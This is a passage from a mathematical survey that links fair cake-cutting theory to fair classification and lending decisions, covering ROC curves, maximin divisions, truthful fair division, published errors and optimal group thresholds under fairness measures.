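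The frontier also shows how scores are distributed. At a smooth point, the frontier's slope gives the cut-off t, and the share of people below the cut-off is η − ρ + π. At group A's corner, this is 0.35 − 0.45 + 0.6 = 0.5, the share of low scorers. Favier and Calders use this to prove that two populations with the same achievable set must have the same distribution of scores.

People who build classifiers usually draw the same information as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off varies. Since the true positive rate is ρ/π and the false positive rate is 1 − η/(1 − π), we get the ROC curve by flipping the frontier from left to right and rescaling it to fill the unit square.

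| Rule for group A | (η, ρ) | (false positive rate, true positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everybody | (0.40, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Accept only the high scorers | (0.35, 0.45) | (0.125, 0.75) |
| Accept everybody | (0, 0.60) | (1, 1) |

The stretching changes the slopes from −9 and −3/7 to 6 and 2/7, which are likelihood ratios. A person with the positive label is six times as likely to be a high scorer as a person with the negative label (0.75 against 0.125). To turn odds into a likelihood ratio, we multiply by (1 − π)/π, which is 2/3 for group A.

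The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of a classifier, is 0.8125 for group A. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the positive label scores higher than a randomly chosen person with the negative label, counting ties as one half. It is related to the area of the achievable set, which is 0.15. Dividing 0.15 by π(1 − π) = 0.24 gives 0.625, which equals 2 × 0.8125 − 1.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

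Statisticians know the two-label result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the answer to the question about hypothesis tests that Weinstein and Zeckhauser treated as a problem of division. Among all tests whose false positive rate is at most α, the lemma identifies one with the highest true positive rate. After seeing data x, this test accepts the positive hypothesis when the likelihood ratio

P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)

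is above a certain cut-off, rejects it when the ratio is below the cut-off, and if necessary decides at random when the two are equal.

The likelihood ratio is the odds multiplied by a factor that is the same for everybody, so a cut-off on the likelihood ratio is also a cut-off on the score.

Suppose a lender wants to accept at most 30 per cent of the people in group A who would default. Accepting all the high scorers admits 12.5 per cent of these defaulters. Accepting all the low scorers would admit the other 87.5 per cent, so the lender can accept only a fifth of them, chosen at random. The true positive rate is then 0.75 + 0.25/5 = 0.80, the highest possible within the limit.

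Weller's theorem extends the lemma to any number of labels, with a separate likelihood-ratio comparison for each pair.

### Scores that are only estimates

The theorem requires true scores, but a lender has only estimates. Favier and Calders point out that the ROC curve corresponds to the Pareto-optimal rules only if the predicted scores are correct.

Estimates are calibrated if, among the people with an estimate of r, a share r have the positive label. If miscalibrated estimates still put people in the right order, the lender can reach the right frontier but will probably choose the wrong point on it. Suppose a model gives group A's high scorers an estimate of 0.95 and its low scorers 0.55. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts everybody and is right 60 per cent of the time instead of 80. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would solve the problem.

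If the estimates rank people in the wrong order, there may be no cut-off that is good enough. For example, a population might be split equally among people with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, whom a model estimates at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. The lender would then accept the people who score 0.5 before those who score 0.8.

| Share accepted | (η, ρ) with true scores | (η, ρ) with estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0) | (0.50, 0) |
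| One third | (0.43, 0.27) | (0.33, 0.17) |
| Two thirds | (0.27, 0.43) | (0.27, 0.43) |
| All | (0, 0.50) | (0, 0.50) |

A lender that can accept only a third of applicants is right half the time, although it could be right 70 per cent of the time. With true scores, the frontier gets flatter as the lender accepts more people, because the odds fall. Here the slope goes from −1 to −4 and then to −1/4, so the curve has a dent. An auditor who sees a dent too large to be chance knows that the estimates rank applicants in the wrong order.

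The lender can fix this model by recalibrating it. Records of past loans would show that 50 per cent of people with an estimate of 0.7 repay, compared with 80 per cent of those with an estimate of 0.6. Replacing each estimate with the observed repayment rate restores the correct order.

But calibration alone doesn't guarantee an efficient division. A model that gives everyone in group A an estimate of 0.6 is calibrated but useless for choosing among them. In a less extreme case, a model flags half of group A, and 80 per cent of the people it flags are high scorers, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The calibrated estimates are 0.78 for those it flags and 0.42 for the others. Accepting everyone with a flag gives (0.29, 0.39), which is lower in both coordinates than the frontier point (0.35, 0.45), because a tenth of the group are low scorers who get loans and another tenth are high scorers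 who don't.

Calibrated estimates are the true scores of a coarser cake, in which people with the same estimate are indistinguishable. Weller's theorem applies to that cake, so a cut-off is the best way to use the estimates. But the estimates themselves may not be the best use of what the lender knows about its applicants.

A model can also be calibrated for a whole population but inaccurate within groups. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and high scorers repay with probability 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B. A model that ignores group membership gives them all a calibrated estimate of 0.8. If a lender loses three times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, its cut-off is 0.75, so it accepts the high scorers in both groups. It loses money on those in group B, an average of 3 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.2 times the profit from a good loan. Separate cut-offs would help only if the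 lender knew how far off the estimates were in each group.

Favier and Calders recommend that practitioners focus on building well-calibrated classifiers, meaning models that assign each individual the correct probability. This requirement is stronger than the usual sense of calibration and harder to check. Each applicant either repays or doesn't, so lenders can use records to confirm average repayment rates for groups of similar people, but not one person's score. They also usually have no repayment records for the people they rejected.

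Favier and Calders also warn against relying on scores from a model trained to satisfy a fairness measure. To meet its target, such a model might rank weaker candidates above stronger ones from the same group. A lender that applied a cut-off to those scores would appear to be using an efficient rule, because the true scores would be hidden.

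## Bounds shared by cake division and hypothesis testing

If 95 per cent of applicants would repay, a lender that accepts everyone is right 95 per cent of the time but never identifies a defaulter. The lender can avoid such decisions by looking at recall, the share of a label's true members who receive that label. The recalls of the positive and negative labels are the true positive and true negative rates. A cautious lender might choose the rule that makes the lower of these two rates as high as possible.

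In cake-cutting, this rule is a maximin division, which makes the worst-served player as well off as possible. When every player values the whole cake at 1, it maximizes the smallest of the values μ₁(S₁), …, μₙ(Sₙ). If the players are labels, the value of a label's own piece is then its recall. Some division always attains the maximum because the achievable set is closed.

In group A, accepting only the high scorers gives recalls of 0.75 for the positive label and 0.875 for the negative label. If the lender also accepts a share b of the low scorers, the recalls become 0.75 + 0.25b and 0.875 − 0.875b. The two recalls are equal at b = 1/9, where both are 0.778. Accuracy is then also 0.778, slightly below the 0.80 of the most accurate rule.

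### A guarantee from the total value

*Optimal-Partitioning Inequalities for Nonatomic Probability Measures* (Elton, Hill and Kertz, 1986) shows how much value a division can guarantee the worst-off player when the players' tastes differ by a given amount. The difference is measured by M, the largest total value μ₁(S₁) + … + μₙ(Sₙ) that any division can reach. To find M, we give each part of the cake to whoever values it most. M is 1 if all the measures are identical and n if no two players want the same part.

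Let v* be the worst-served player's value in a maximin division. The theorem is that

1/(n + 1 − M) ≤ v* ≤ M/n.

The upper bound is easy to prove because the worst-served player cannot get more than the average, which is at most M/n. The lower bound requires a long induction on the number of players. Dubins and Spanier had already shown that everyone can get more than 1/n whenever two measures differ. M is greater than 1 in that case, so the lower bound quantifies their result.

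For two labels, M has a familiar meaning in statistics. The total variation distance d between two measures is the largest difference between the values they give to the same piece. If a lender accepts the set S, the two recalls add up to

μ₁(S) + (1 − μ₀(S)) = 1 + (μ₁(S) − μ₀(S)),

where μ₁ is the scaled measure of the positive label and μ₀ that of the negative label. The largest possible sum is 1 + d, so M = 1 + d and the guarantee becomes 1/(2 − d). In group A, d = 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, which guarantees 0.727.

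With two labels there is also a short proof. Start with a rule whose recalls add up to 1 + d, and let h be the higher recall and g the gap between the two. Mix this rule with one that gives everybody the label with the lower recall. If the second rule has weight g/(1 + g), both recalls equal

h/(1 + g).

The original recalls add up to 1 + d, so if the gap between them is g, the higher recall is h = (1 + d + g)/2. In group A, the ratio h/(1 + g) is 0.875/1.125 = 0.778. This ratio gets smaller as the gap grows. The gap is widest when the recalls are 1 and d, so the ratio's minimum is 1/(2 − d).

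This worst case can occur. Suppose 62.5 per cent of applicants who would repay have a guarantor, nobody who would default has one, and the applicants without guarantors all look alike. The lender accepts everyone with a guarantor and 3/11 of the rest, and both recalls are 8/11, or 0.727. So a lender that knew only d could not guarantee more than the theorem's bound.

The table compares the bounds with the true maximin value in five problems. The fourth is an example from Elton and colleagues in which one player values an interval evenly and the other has density 2x. The best single cut is at c = 0.618, where c = 1 − c². The last row uses the six goods that Weinstein and Zeckhauser divided among three people, with each person's total scaled to 1.

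| Problem | M | Guaranteed | Maximin value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.625 | 0.727 | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| Group B | 1.40 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Alice and George | 1.30 | 0.588 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Densities 1 and 2x | 1.25 | 0.571 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| Six goods, three people | 1.40 | 0.385 | 0.458 | 0.467 |

The theorem assumes atomless measures, but group A consists of two blocks. Elton and colleagues cover this case with a second version, in which people divide indivisible objects by lottery and the same bounds apply to expected values.

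A maximin rule balances labels but can leave social groups unequal. A lender that used the rule in each group would have a true positive rate of 0.778 in group A and 0.70 in group B, a wider gap than if it accepted only the high scorers.

### When the base rate is unknown

Recall doesn't depend on how common a label is, which makes the maximin rule useful to a lender that doesn't know the base rate. Suppose the share p of group A that would repay changes, while the mix of high and low scorers among repayers and among defaulters stays the same. A lender that knew p could reach an accuracy equal to the largest of three numbers:

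- 1 − p, by rejecting everybody;
- 0.75p + 0.875(1 − p), by accepting only the high scorers;
- p, by accepting everybody.

This best accuracy is lowest at p = 7/9, where it is 7/9, or 0.778. That is the maximin value again, and the match is no accident. Elton and colleagues prove that, for any number of players,

v* = min over weights p of max over divisions of Σ pᵢμᵢ(Sᵢ),

where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If we read the weights as base rates, the right-hand side is the accuracy of the best rule under the least favourable base rates. The lender's maximin rule is right 77.8 per cent of the time whatever p is, because both of its recalls are 0.778. The assumption about the mix matters, though. A recession might raise the number of defaults and also change who defaults, and then the recalls themselves would change.

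Statisticians usually state the same problem in terms of errors. An observation comes from one of n known distributions, and we have to guess which. The minimax risk R is the smallest achievable value of the largest error probability, so R = 1 − v*. The bounds become

(n − M)/n ≤ R ≤ (n − M)/(n + 1 − M).

For group A they put R between 0.188 and 0.273, and the true value is 0.222.

Hill and Tong (1989), in *Optimal-Partitioning Inequalities in Classification and Multi-Hypotheses Testing*, developed such inequalities for location families, which are sets of distributions with the same shape but different positions. For example, if a measuring instrument has the same error distribution for every patient and each disease shifts the average reading by a different amount, the distributions of readings for the diseases form a location family. Their bounds use how tightly the common distribution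 is concentrated. One measure of this is the Lévy concentration, the largest probability that an interval of a given length can contain.

When two symmetric, single-peaked distributions differ only by a shift of θ, the best cut is halfway between their peaks. The probability of error is (1 − Q)/2, where Q is the Lévy concentration for length θ. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and peaks 2 apart, Q is 0.683, so the minimax risk is 0.159. A more concentrated distribution would overlap less with its shifted copy and lead to fewer errors.

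Hill and Tong conjectured the best possible bound in terms of Lévy concentration. Hill (1993) listed this as an open problem in a survey of the inequalities that cake-cutting shares with probability and statistics. Allaart (1998), in *Minimax Risk Inequalities for the Location-Parameter Classification Problem*, proved the conjecture for continuous distributions and a single observation. Allaart also found sharp bounds for repeated independent observations, which matter in practice because a doctor can often repeat a test.

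### Monotone likelihood ratios

Researchers have also used a condition from statistics, the monotone likelihood ratio, to solve a problem in cake division. Two densities f₁ and f₂ on a line satisfy this condition if f₂(x)/f₁(x) never falls as x increases. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between them uses a cut-off on this ratio, so when the ratio is monotone, a cut-off on x is enough. Normal distributions with equal variance satisfy the condition, as do any two linear densities that are positive throughout the cake.

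In *Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, Siddharth Barman and Nidhi Rathi use this condition to divide a cake into connected pieces, one per player. Connected pieces are often needed when dividing land or machine time. An envy-free division of this kind exists under mild assumptions, but Walter Stromquist proved in 2008 that no finite procedure based on queries can always find one. Envy-free protocols such as Aziz and Mackenzie's are consistent with this result because they may give players scattered pieces. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for connected pieces can always get arbitrarily close to the maximum total value, or to the maximum value for the worst-served player.

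Barman and Rathi assume that the players can be ordered so that the ratio of each player's density to the previous player's never falls from left to right across the cake. They then look for a "ripple division", in which every player except the last is indifferent between their own piece and the next piece to the right.

Suppose three players have densities 1.5 − x, 1 and 0.5 + x on the interval from 0 to 1. The first cut determines the others. If it is at 0.25, player 1 values the piece to its left at 0.344. For player 1 to value the second piece equally, the second cut must be at 0.565. For player 2 to value the second and third pieces equally, they must be the same length, so the third piece ends at 0.879, short of the end of the cake. If the first cut were at 0.3, the third piece would extend past the end. Repeatedly halving the interval between 0.25 and 0.3 leads to cuts at 0.277 and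 0.638.

| | Left piece | Middle piece | Right piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to player 1 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.246 |
| Value to player 2 | 0.277 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| Value to player 3 | 0.177 | 0.346 | 0.477 |

No player envies another, even though the search compared only neighbouring pieces, because the monotone ratio implies the other comparisons. Player 2 is indifferent between the middle and right pieces, and player 1 favours the left more than player 2 does, so player 1 values the middle piece at least as highly as the right one. Player 1 is also indifferent between the left and middle pieces, and therefore does not envy player 3. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that players 2 and 3 envy no one.

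The second cut is at (17 − √65)/14, which is irrational even though the densities have simple coefficients. No algorithm can write down all the digits of such a cut, so Barman and Rathi allow envy up to a small η. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of players, log(1/η) and the logarithm of a constant that limits how fast values and cuts can change.

To find the maximin division, Barman and Rathi use the fact that the left-to-right order of the players determines who gets which piece. The algorithm picks a target value and moves along the cake from left to right, cutting off a piece worth exactly the target to each player in turn. If the cake runs out before every player has a piece, the target was too high. In the example, this search gives cuts at 0.298 and 0.702, and every player gets a piece worth 0.403. Here M is 1.25, so the bounds of Elton and colleagues are 0.364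 and 0.417. To maximize total value, Barman and Rathi use dynamic programming, solving the problem for longer and longer stretches of cake from the left end.

Sorting people by score always meets this condition with two labels, but with three there may be no order that does. If a single blood pressure reading separates patients with low, normal and high pressure, and the likelihood ratios rise with the reading, the same algorithm still finds the two cuts that maximize the lowest of the three recalls.

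### Private values and truthful reports

Much of cake-cutting theory deals with obstacles that don't arise when the players are labels. Aziz and Mackenzie's envy-free protocol needs many queries because only the players know what they want. A label's values are facts about the population, and a lender estimates them all from the same records. The lender's difficulty is sampling error. If 75 per cent of repayers are above a cut-off, an estimate of that share from a random sample of 400 repayers has a standard error of about two percentage points. Cake-cutting queries return exact answers, so bounds on the number of queries don't show how many records the lender needs.

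Lying is the other obstacle. Mossel and Tamuz (2018) point out in *Truthful Fair Division* that cut-and-choose rewards a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes. Suppose Nora values the chocolate at 0.8 and the vanilla at 0.2. She can put all the chocolate and slightly less than a sixth of the vanilla on one plate. Tom values that plate at just under 0.5, so he takes the other. Nora gets about 0.83, while an honest cut into two plates she values equally would guarantee her only 0.5.

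A maximin division has the same weakness if it relies on reported values. With honest reports, Nora gives Tom all the vanilla and a sixth of the chocolate, and each gets a share they value at 2/3. If Nora claims to value the chocolate at only 0.6, the maximin division based on the reports gives her all of it, which is actually worth 0.8 to her.

Mossel and Tamuz prove that no deterministic procedure can prevent players from gaining by misreporting their values if it gives all k players exactly 1/k when their reports agree and more than 1/k when they differ. Suppose everyone reports the same values and player 1 gets a piece C, but player 1 actually values only C. Reporting the common values then gives player 1 a piece worth 1. An honest report could do as well only if player 1 still got everything of value in C. In the simplest version of the argument, that means all of C, which leaves the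 other k − 1 players with (k − 1)/k of the cake by their own measure, so they cannot each get more than 1/k.

Mossel and Tamuz avoid this problem with lotteries. In the simplest, everyone reports their values, and a referee finds an exact division according to those reports and assigns the pieces at random. Each player's expected value is 1/k whatever they report, but only an honest player is certain to get 1/k. A second procedure draws a division at random and uses it if every player's piece is worth more than 1/k according to their own report. Otherwise, it runs the first lottery. Honesty maximizes a player's expected value, and if tastes differ, an honest player expects more than 1/k.

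A lender computing a maximin rule doesn't need a mechanism that makes cake-cutting players honest, because the players here are labels, and no label benefits from a false report. Applicants may still lie about their income, which distorts the values that the lender estimates. Such a mechanism wouldn't stop them, because applicants are part of the cake, not players.

### Errors in published theorems

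Anyone who borrows a fair-division theorem should check its conditions. In two notes from 2008, *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting* and *Cutting Cakes Correctly*, Theodore Hill listed errors in "Better Ways to Cut a Cake", a 2006 article by Brams, Jones and Klamler in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. The errors include the claims that cut-and-choose is Pareto-optimal and that every envy-free division made with n − 1 parallel cuts is efficient.

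Hill and Morrison (2008), in *Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division*, give an example with a cake in four quarters. One player values the first and third quarters at 0.4 each and the others at 0.1 each, and the second player's values are the reverse. A cut in the middle gives each player 0.5, so neither envies the other. But if each took their two favourite quarters, both would get 0.8.

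The example would also mislead a lender. If the quarters are age bands and the players are labels, a single age limit in the middle gives both labels a recall of 0.5, no better than tossing a coin, whereas a cut-off on the score gives 0.8. Barman and Rathi proved that the claim about envy-free divisions holds under monotone likelihood ratios, but their result doesn't apply here because the ratio goes up and down with age.

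Corrections also need checking, as another of Hill and Morrison's examples shows. Player 1 values an interval evenly, and player 2 values only its first and last quarters. Cutting at 1/2 gives both players 0.5, while cutting at 1/4 and giving player 2 the left piece leaves player 2 with 0.5 and raises player 1 to 0.75. The cut at 1/2 is therefore not Pareto-optimal in the usual sense. Hill and Morrison add that it isn't even weakly Pareto-optimal among single-cut divisions, but for that to be true, another cut would have to make both players strictly better off. No such cut exists, because player 2 can get more than 0.5 only if player 1 gets less than 0.25.

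Some of the mistakes come from terminology. Brams and colleagues assumed "absolutely continuous" measures and took this to mean that no piece is worthless to one player but valuable to another. That condition is called mutual absolute continuity, and it is stronger than absolute continuity, which in standard usage only means that pieces with no length or volume have no value. Under the weaker condition, one player may still find chocolate worthless when another loves it. When applied to labels, mutual absolute continuity is what Favier and Calders call aleatoric uncertainty, so someone who borrowed a cake-cutting result and confused the two conditions would be assuming that nobody's label is certain.

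Definitions of strategy-proofness have caused trouble too. The 2006 article called a procedure strategy-proof unless a player could do "assuredly" better by lying, whatever the other players' values. Hill and Morrison point out that every fair procedure passes this test. If all n players have the same values, somebody gets at most 1/n, so no lie can guarantee that player more. Brams and colleagues then proposed that a procedure should fail if a player has a lie that never hurts them and sometimes helps. Their own Surplus Procedure for two players fails this test, because a player can gain by understating the value of the cake near their halfway point.

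*Continuity Assumptions in Cake-Cutting* (2016) discusses a smaller confusion, between measures that have a density and measures that only have a continuous distribution function. The Cantor distribution has a continuous distribution function but no density, because it puts all its weight on a set of length zero without giving any single point positive weight. According to the paper, the confusion doesn't affect the results of the works it examines. The confusion doesn't affect the translation into classifiers either, because a label's measure always has a density relative to the population, even when it has none relative to length.

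## Fairness measures for which group thresholds are optimal

A decision-maker can usually satisfy a fairness measure in several ways, some of them perverse. Favier and Calders imagine a university that uses a model to predict which applicants would graduate. The model is stricter with women than with men, so its precision is higher for women. The law requires similar precision for both. The university refuses to admit fewer men, so it has to lower the precision for women.

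Suppose a college admits 100 women, of whom 90 would graduate, and needs to reduce its precision for women to 0.75. It could lower their cut-off, but if the women just below it have a score of 0.7, the college would have to admit 300 more. Its overworked staff prefer to cherry-pick by admitting 20 women who are certain to drop out, which also gives a precision of 90/120 = 0.75.

Formally, a rule does not cherry-pick if, for any two people x and x′ in the same group,

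P(y = 1 | x) < P(y = 1 | x′) implies P(ŷ(x′) = 0 | ŷ(x) = 1) = 0.

If the rule makes a separate random draw for each person, the definition requires x′ to be certain of acceptance whenever x has any chance of it. It compares only members of the same group, so a university that accepts a woman with a score of 0.6 and rejects a man with 0.65 is not cherry-picking. Favier and Calders consider such differences between groups easier to justify, because they may compensate for bias or carry out an affirmative action policy.

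### A geometric test

Favier and Calders prove that we can detect cherry-picking from the achievable set. A rule avoids cherry-picking, except possibly on a set of people of measure zero, exactly when, in each group, no other rule has both a higher η and a higher ρ.

Suppose first that a rule cherry-picks among a non-negligible share of a group. Then there is some score such that the rule accepts people below it and rejects people above it. Consider an equal share w of each, where the accepted people have average score s and the rejected people have average score s′. Swapping their decisions raises ρ by w(s′ − s) and η by w((1 − s) − (1 − s′)), which is the same amount. So the new rule does better on both rates.

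Conversely, a rule that doesn't cherry-pick accepts everyone above some cut-off t in each group and rejects everyone below it. Like any threshold rule, it maximizes tη + (1 − t)ρ in each group, so no other rule has both a higher η and a higher ρ.

For example, a lender that accepts two thirds of group A's high scorers and one third of its low scorers has rates of (0.25, 0.35). The rejected high scorers and the accepted low scorers are each a sixth of the group. If the lender accepts those high scorers instead of those low scorers, both rates rise by 0.6/6 = 0.1, to (0.35, 0.45).

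This condition is Weller's weaker version of Pareto-optimality, which is equivalent to the usual one under aleatoric uncertainty. Without that uncertainty, a rule can be wasteful even if it never cherry-picks. For example, a lender that rejects everybody is wasteful if some applicants are sure to repay, but it doesn't cherry-pick because it accepts nobody.

Efficiency must also be judged within each group here. A lender that accepts everybody in group A and nobody in group B is efficient within each group and doesn't cherry-pick. It is inefficient across the whole population, because it accepts people who score 0.3 in group A and rejects people who score 0.7 in group B.

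### The fairness problem

Favier and Calders consider a decision-maker who wants to

maximize E − |F(A) − F(B)|.

E is an evaluation metric, such as accuracy, computed over the whole population. F is a fairness quantity, such as the true positive rate, computed for one group at a time. Multiplying F by a constant changes the weight given to the gap between groups.

Both E and F may depend on η, ρ and the achievable set. They must vary continuously with all three and have continuous derivatives in η and ρ. The distance between two achievable sets is the area that lies in exactly one of them. A measure that depends on the achievable set can account for the base rate and for how hard the problem is. For instance, an accuracy of 0.70 is the best possible in group B but well below the best possible in group A.

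This definition excludes individual fairness, because F depends on a group's rates and not on which of two similar people gets the loan. It also treats a gap in favour of group A the same as an equal gap in favour of group B, whereas a policy meant to protect a minority might penalize only one of these gaps. Favier and Calders say their theory extends to such asymmetric goals. Equalized odds doesn't fit the definition directly, because it compares two quantities at once.

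### Reaching the frontier without changing the gap

The main positive result, Theorem 7 in the paper, concerns fairness quantities for which

∂F/∂η · ∂F/∂ρ ≤ 0

at every point. In other words, there is no point where F rises with both rates or falls with both. For every such F, every evaluation metric and every pair of groups, at least one optimal rule doesn't cherry-pick.

The proof starts with any optimal rule, which exists because the objective is continuous and the achievable sets are closed and bounded. Suppose this rule cherry-picks in group A, and let p be the point given by its rates there. By the geometric test, p lies inside the outer edge of group A's achievable set, which consists of the points where no rule improves both rates. We want a point on this edge that has the same value of F and whose rates are both at least as high as p's.

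We can usually reach the edge by following the contour line of F through p up and to the right, since its slope, −(∂F/∂η)/(∂F/∂ρ), is never negative under the theorem's condition. But the contour may not be a smooth curve where both derivatives are zero. The following argument covers every case.

1. Let G = F + ε(η + ρ) for a small ε > 0. At every point, at least one derivative of F is zero or positive, so at least one derivative of G is positive.
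2. Look for the maximum of G among the achievable points that are no lower than p in either rate. It must be on the outer edge, because from any other point we could increase G by raising η alone or ρ alone.
3. Since η + ρ is at most 1, F at this maximum is at least F(p) − ε. Letting ε shrink to zero gives a point on the edge where F is at least F(p).
4. The same argument with −F in place of F gives a point on the edge where F is at most F(p). F is continuous along the edge, so somewhere between these two points it equals F(p).

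If the lender moves group A to that point, the gap stays the same and neither rate falls, so E doesn't fall and the new rule is also optimal. Doing the same in group B, if necessary, gives an optimal rule that passes the geometric test in both groups.

Favier and Calders's own proof is longer and uses Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory, to find a suitable rule. Two of the proof's inequality signs are reversed, but the theorem is correct.

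### Three measures that satisfy the condition

Favier and Calders apply the theorem to three common measures.

| Measure | F | ∂F/∂η | ∂F/∂ρ | Way to the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | ρ − η + 1 − π | −1 | 1 | raise both rates equally |
| Equal opportunity | ρ/π | 0 | 1/π | keep ρ, raise η |
| Equal false positive rates | 1 − η/(1 − π) | −1/(1 − π) | 0 | keep η, raise ρ |

The lender at (0.25, 0.35) in group A has an accuracy of 0.60. It can improve in a different way under each measure:

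| Quantity held constant | New rule | (η, ρ) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, 0.50 | all high scorers | (0.35, 0.45) | 0.80 |
| True positive rate, 0.583 | 7/9 of the high scorers | (0.361, 0.35) | 0.711 |
| False positive rate, 0.375 | all high scorers and 2/7 of the low scorers | (0.25, 0.493) | 0.743 |

Accuracy and precision rise with both η and ρ, so the theorem doesn't apply to equal accuracy or predictive parity.

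Suppose that groups A and B are the same size and that the lender wants high accuracy and equal opportunity. If it accepts only the high scorers, the true positive rates are 0.75 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and overall accuracy is 0.75. Raising group B's rate to 0.75 would reduce accuracy to 0.733. Rejecting one in fifteen of group A's high scorers instead would lower that group's rate to 0.70 and reduce accuracy only to 0.737, though nobody in group B would gain. The lender would then use a cut-off of 0.9 in group A, with a lottery among the people exactly at the cut-off, and any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 in group B. This rule is optimal if a unit of gap in true positive rates counts for more than about 0.27 units of accuracy.

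### Some optimal rules or all of them

The theorem guarantees only that some optimal rule uses group thresholds. Others may cherry-pick. Suppose that a lender has to make 60 per cent of its decisions correctly, gains nothing from doing better and wants demographic parity. It can accept two thirds of the high scorers and one third of the low scorers in group A, and three quarters and one quarter in group B. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.60. By the lender's own standard, this rule is as good as accepting only the high scorers, although it turns away many of the best applicants. (A smoothed version of this standard fits the definition of an evaluation metric.)

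If the evaluation metric is strict, moving from p to the edge increases its value. A rule that cherry-picks to more than a negligible extent therefore can't be optimal, so every optimal rule uses group thresholds. Accuracy is strict, so the lender in the equal opportunity example has no reason to cherry-pick.

### Earlier theorems for a linear utility

The first proofs that group thresholds are optimal assumed a particular objective. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied decisions to detain defendants before trial. Here y = 1 means that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and a positive decision means detention. If detaining someone costs c times as much as a violent crime, the "immediate utility" of a rule is

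P(ŷ = 1, y = 1) − c · P(ŷ = 1).

Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is above c. With demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule has a separate cut-off for each racial group. Under a third requirement, conditional parity, detention rates must be equal across racial groups among people with the same "legitimate" risk factors, such as number of prior convictions. The best cut-offs then depend on those factors as well as on race.

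For equal false positive rates, Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a swap. Suppose a court releases ten detainees with a risk of 0.2. Eight of them would not have committed a violent crime, so there are eight fewer false positives. The court can then detain 20 people with a risk of 0.6, which adds eight false positives and restores the original total. The expected number of violent crimes prevented rises by 12 − 2 = 10. In the achievable set, this swap is a move straight up, because η stays constant and ρ rises.

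Immediate utility is linear in the two rates, since it equals (1 − c)ρ + cη minus a constant. Favier and Calders's theorem also covers nonlinear metrics, such as the F1 score, 2ρ/(1 + ρ − η), which combines precision and the true positive rate. Their theorem allows atoms (single scores with positive probability), whereas Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that scores have a positive density between 0 and 1. That assumption lets them prove the stronger conclusion that the optimal rule is deterministic and unique up to a set of measure zero.

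They estimated the loss from each requirement using the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, keeping the share detained at 30 per cent. In the table, "low risk" detainees are those whom a single cut-off would release.

| Requirement | Share of detainees at low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
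| Conditional parity | 10% | 4% |

A single cut-off would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the figures would be 32 and 14 per cent. These estimates use arrest for a violent crime within two years as the measure of reoffending. If the police arrest one group more readily than another, the apparent loss from requiring fairness may partly reflect errors in the records. Favier and Calders cite researchers who deliberately biased training data and found that training models under a fairness constraint improved their predictions on unbiased data.

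Even with perfect records, a rule can be optimal under a fairness requirement that isn't worth imposing. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which doctors should screen patients whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5 per cent. About 85 per cent of people qualify, but the share differs between ethnic groups. If doctors instead screened the 85 per cent of each group at highest risk, they would screen some patients who don't need it and miss others who do, so members of every group could be worse off.

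### How far apart the cut-offs should be

Favier and Calders prove that suitable cut-offs exist without giving a formula for them. For accuracy and demographic parity, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives the cut-offs

1/2 + t/(2p_A) and 1/2 − t/(2p_B),

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. We adjust t until the acceptance rates match.

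The formula follows from a marginal argument. Accepting someone with score s instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2s − 1. At the optimum, raising both groups' acceptance rates by the same tiny amount must leave accuracy unchanged, so the distances of the two cut-offs from 1/2, weighted by group size, must cancel. If one group makes up 80 per cent of the population and its cut-off is 0.55, the other group's must be 0.30.

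Suppose two groups are equally large, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first and from 0 to 0.8 in the second. With a single cut-off of 0.5, the lender accepts 50 per cent of the first group and 37.5 per cent of the second. With cut-offs of 0.556 for the first group and 0.444 for the second, it accepts 44.4 per cent of each. Overall accuracy falls only from 73.1 to 72.8 per cent, because the lender's decisions change only for people with scores close to 0.5.

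Later papers extend these results. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives group cut-offs from a generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that a developer can also build these cut-offs into training by weighting errors differently in different groups. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) characterizes optimal rules for more than two labels, a case that Favier and Calders leave out. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the threshold form as a known result to estimate the best possible combinations of fairness and accuracy.

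*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), by Jiang and Dobriban, is the closest work to the cake-cutting approach. They take the convex hull of an existing model's ROC curve in each group, then choose the best point in each hull and reach it with a mixture of threshold rules. For measures that are linear in the rates, such as the three above, this choice is a linear program. For ratios such as precision, they fix a target value to make the problem linear, then search over targets. On COMPAS records and US census income data, they approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with little loss of accuracy. Unlike achievable sets, their hulls depend on a particular model's estimates.

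### When the rule cannot use group membership

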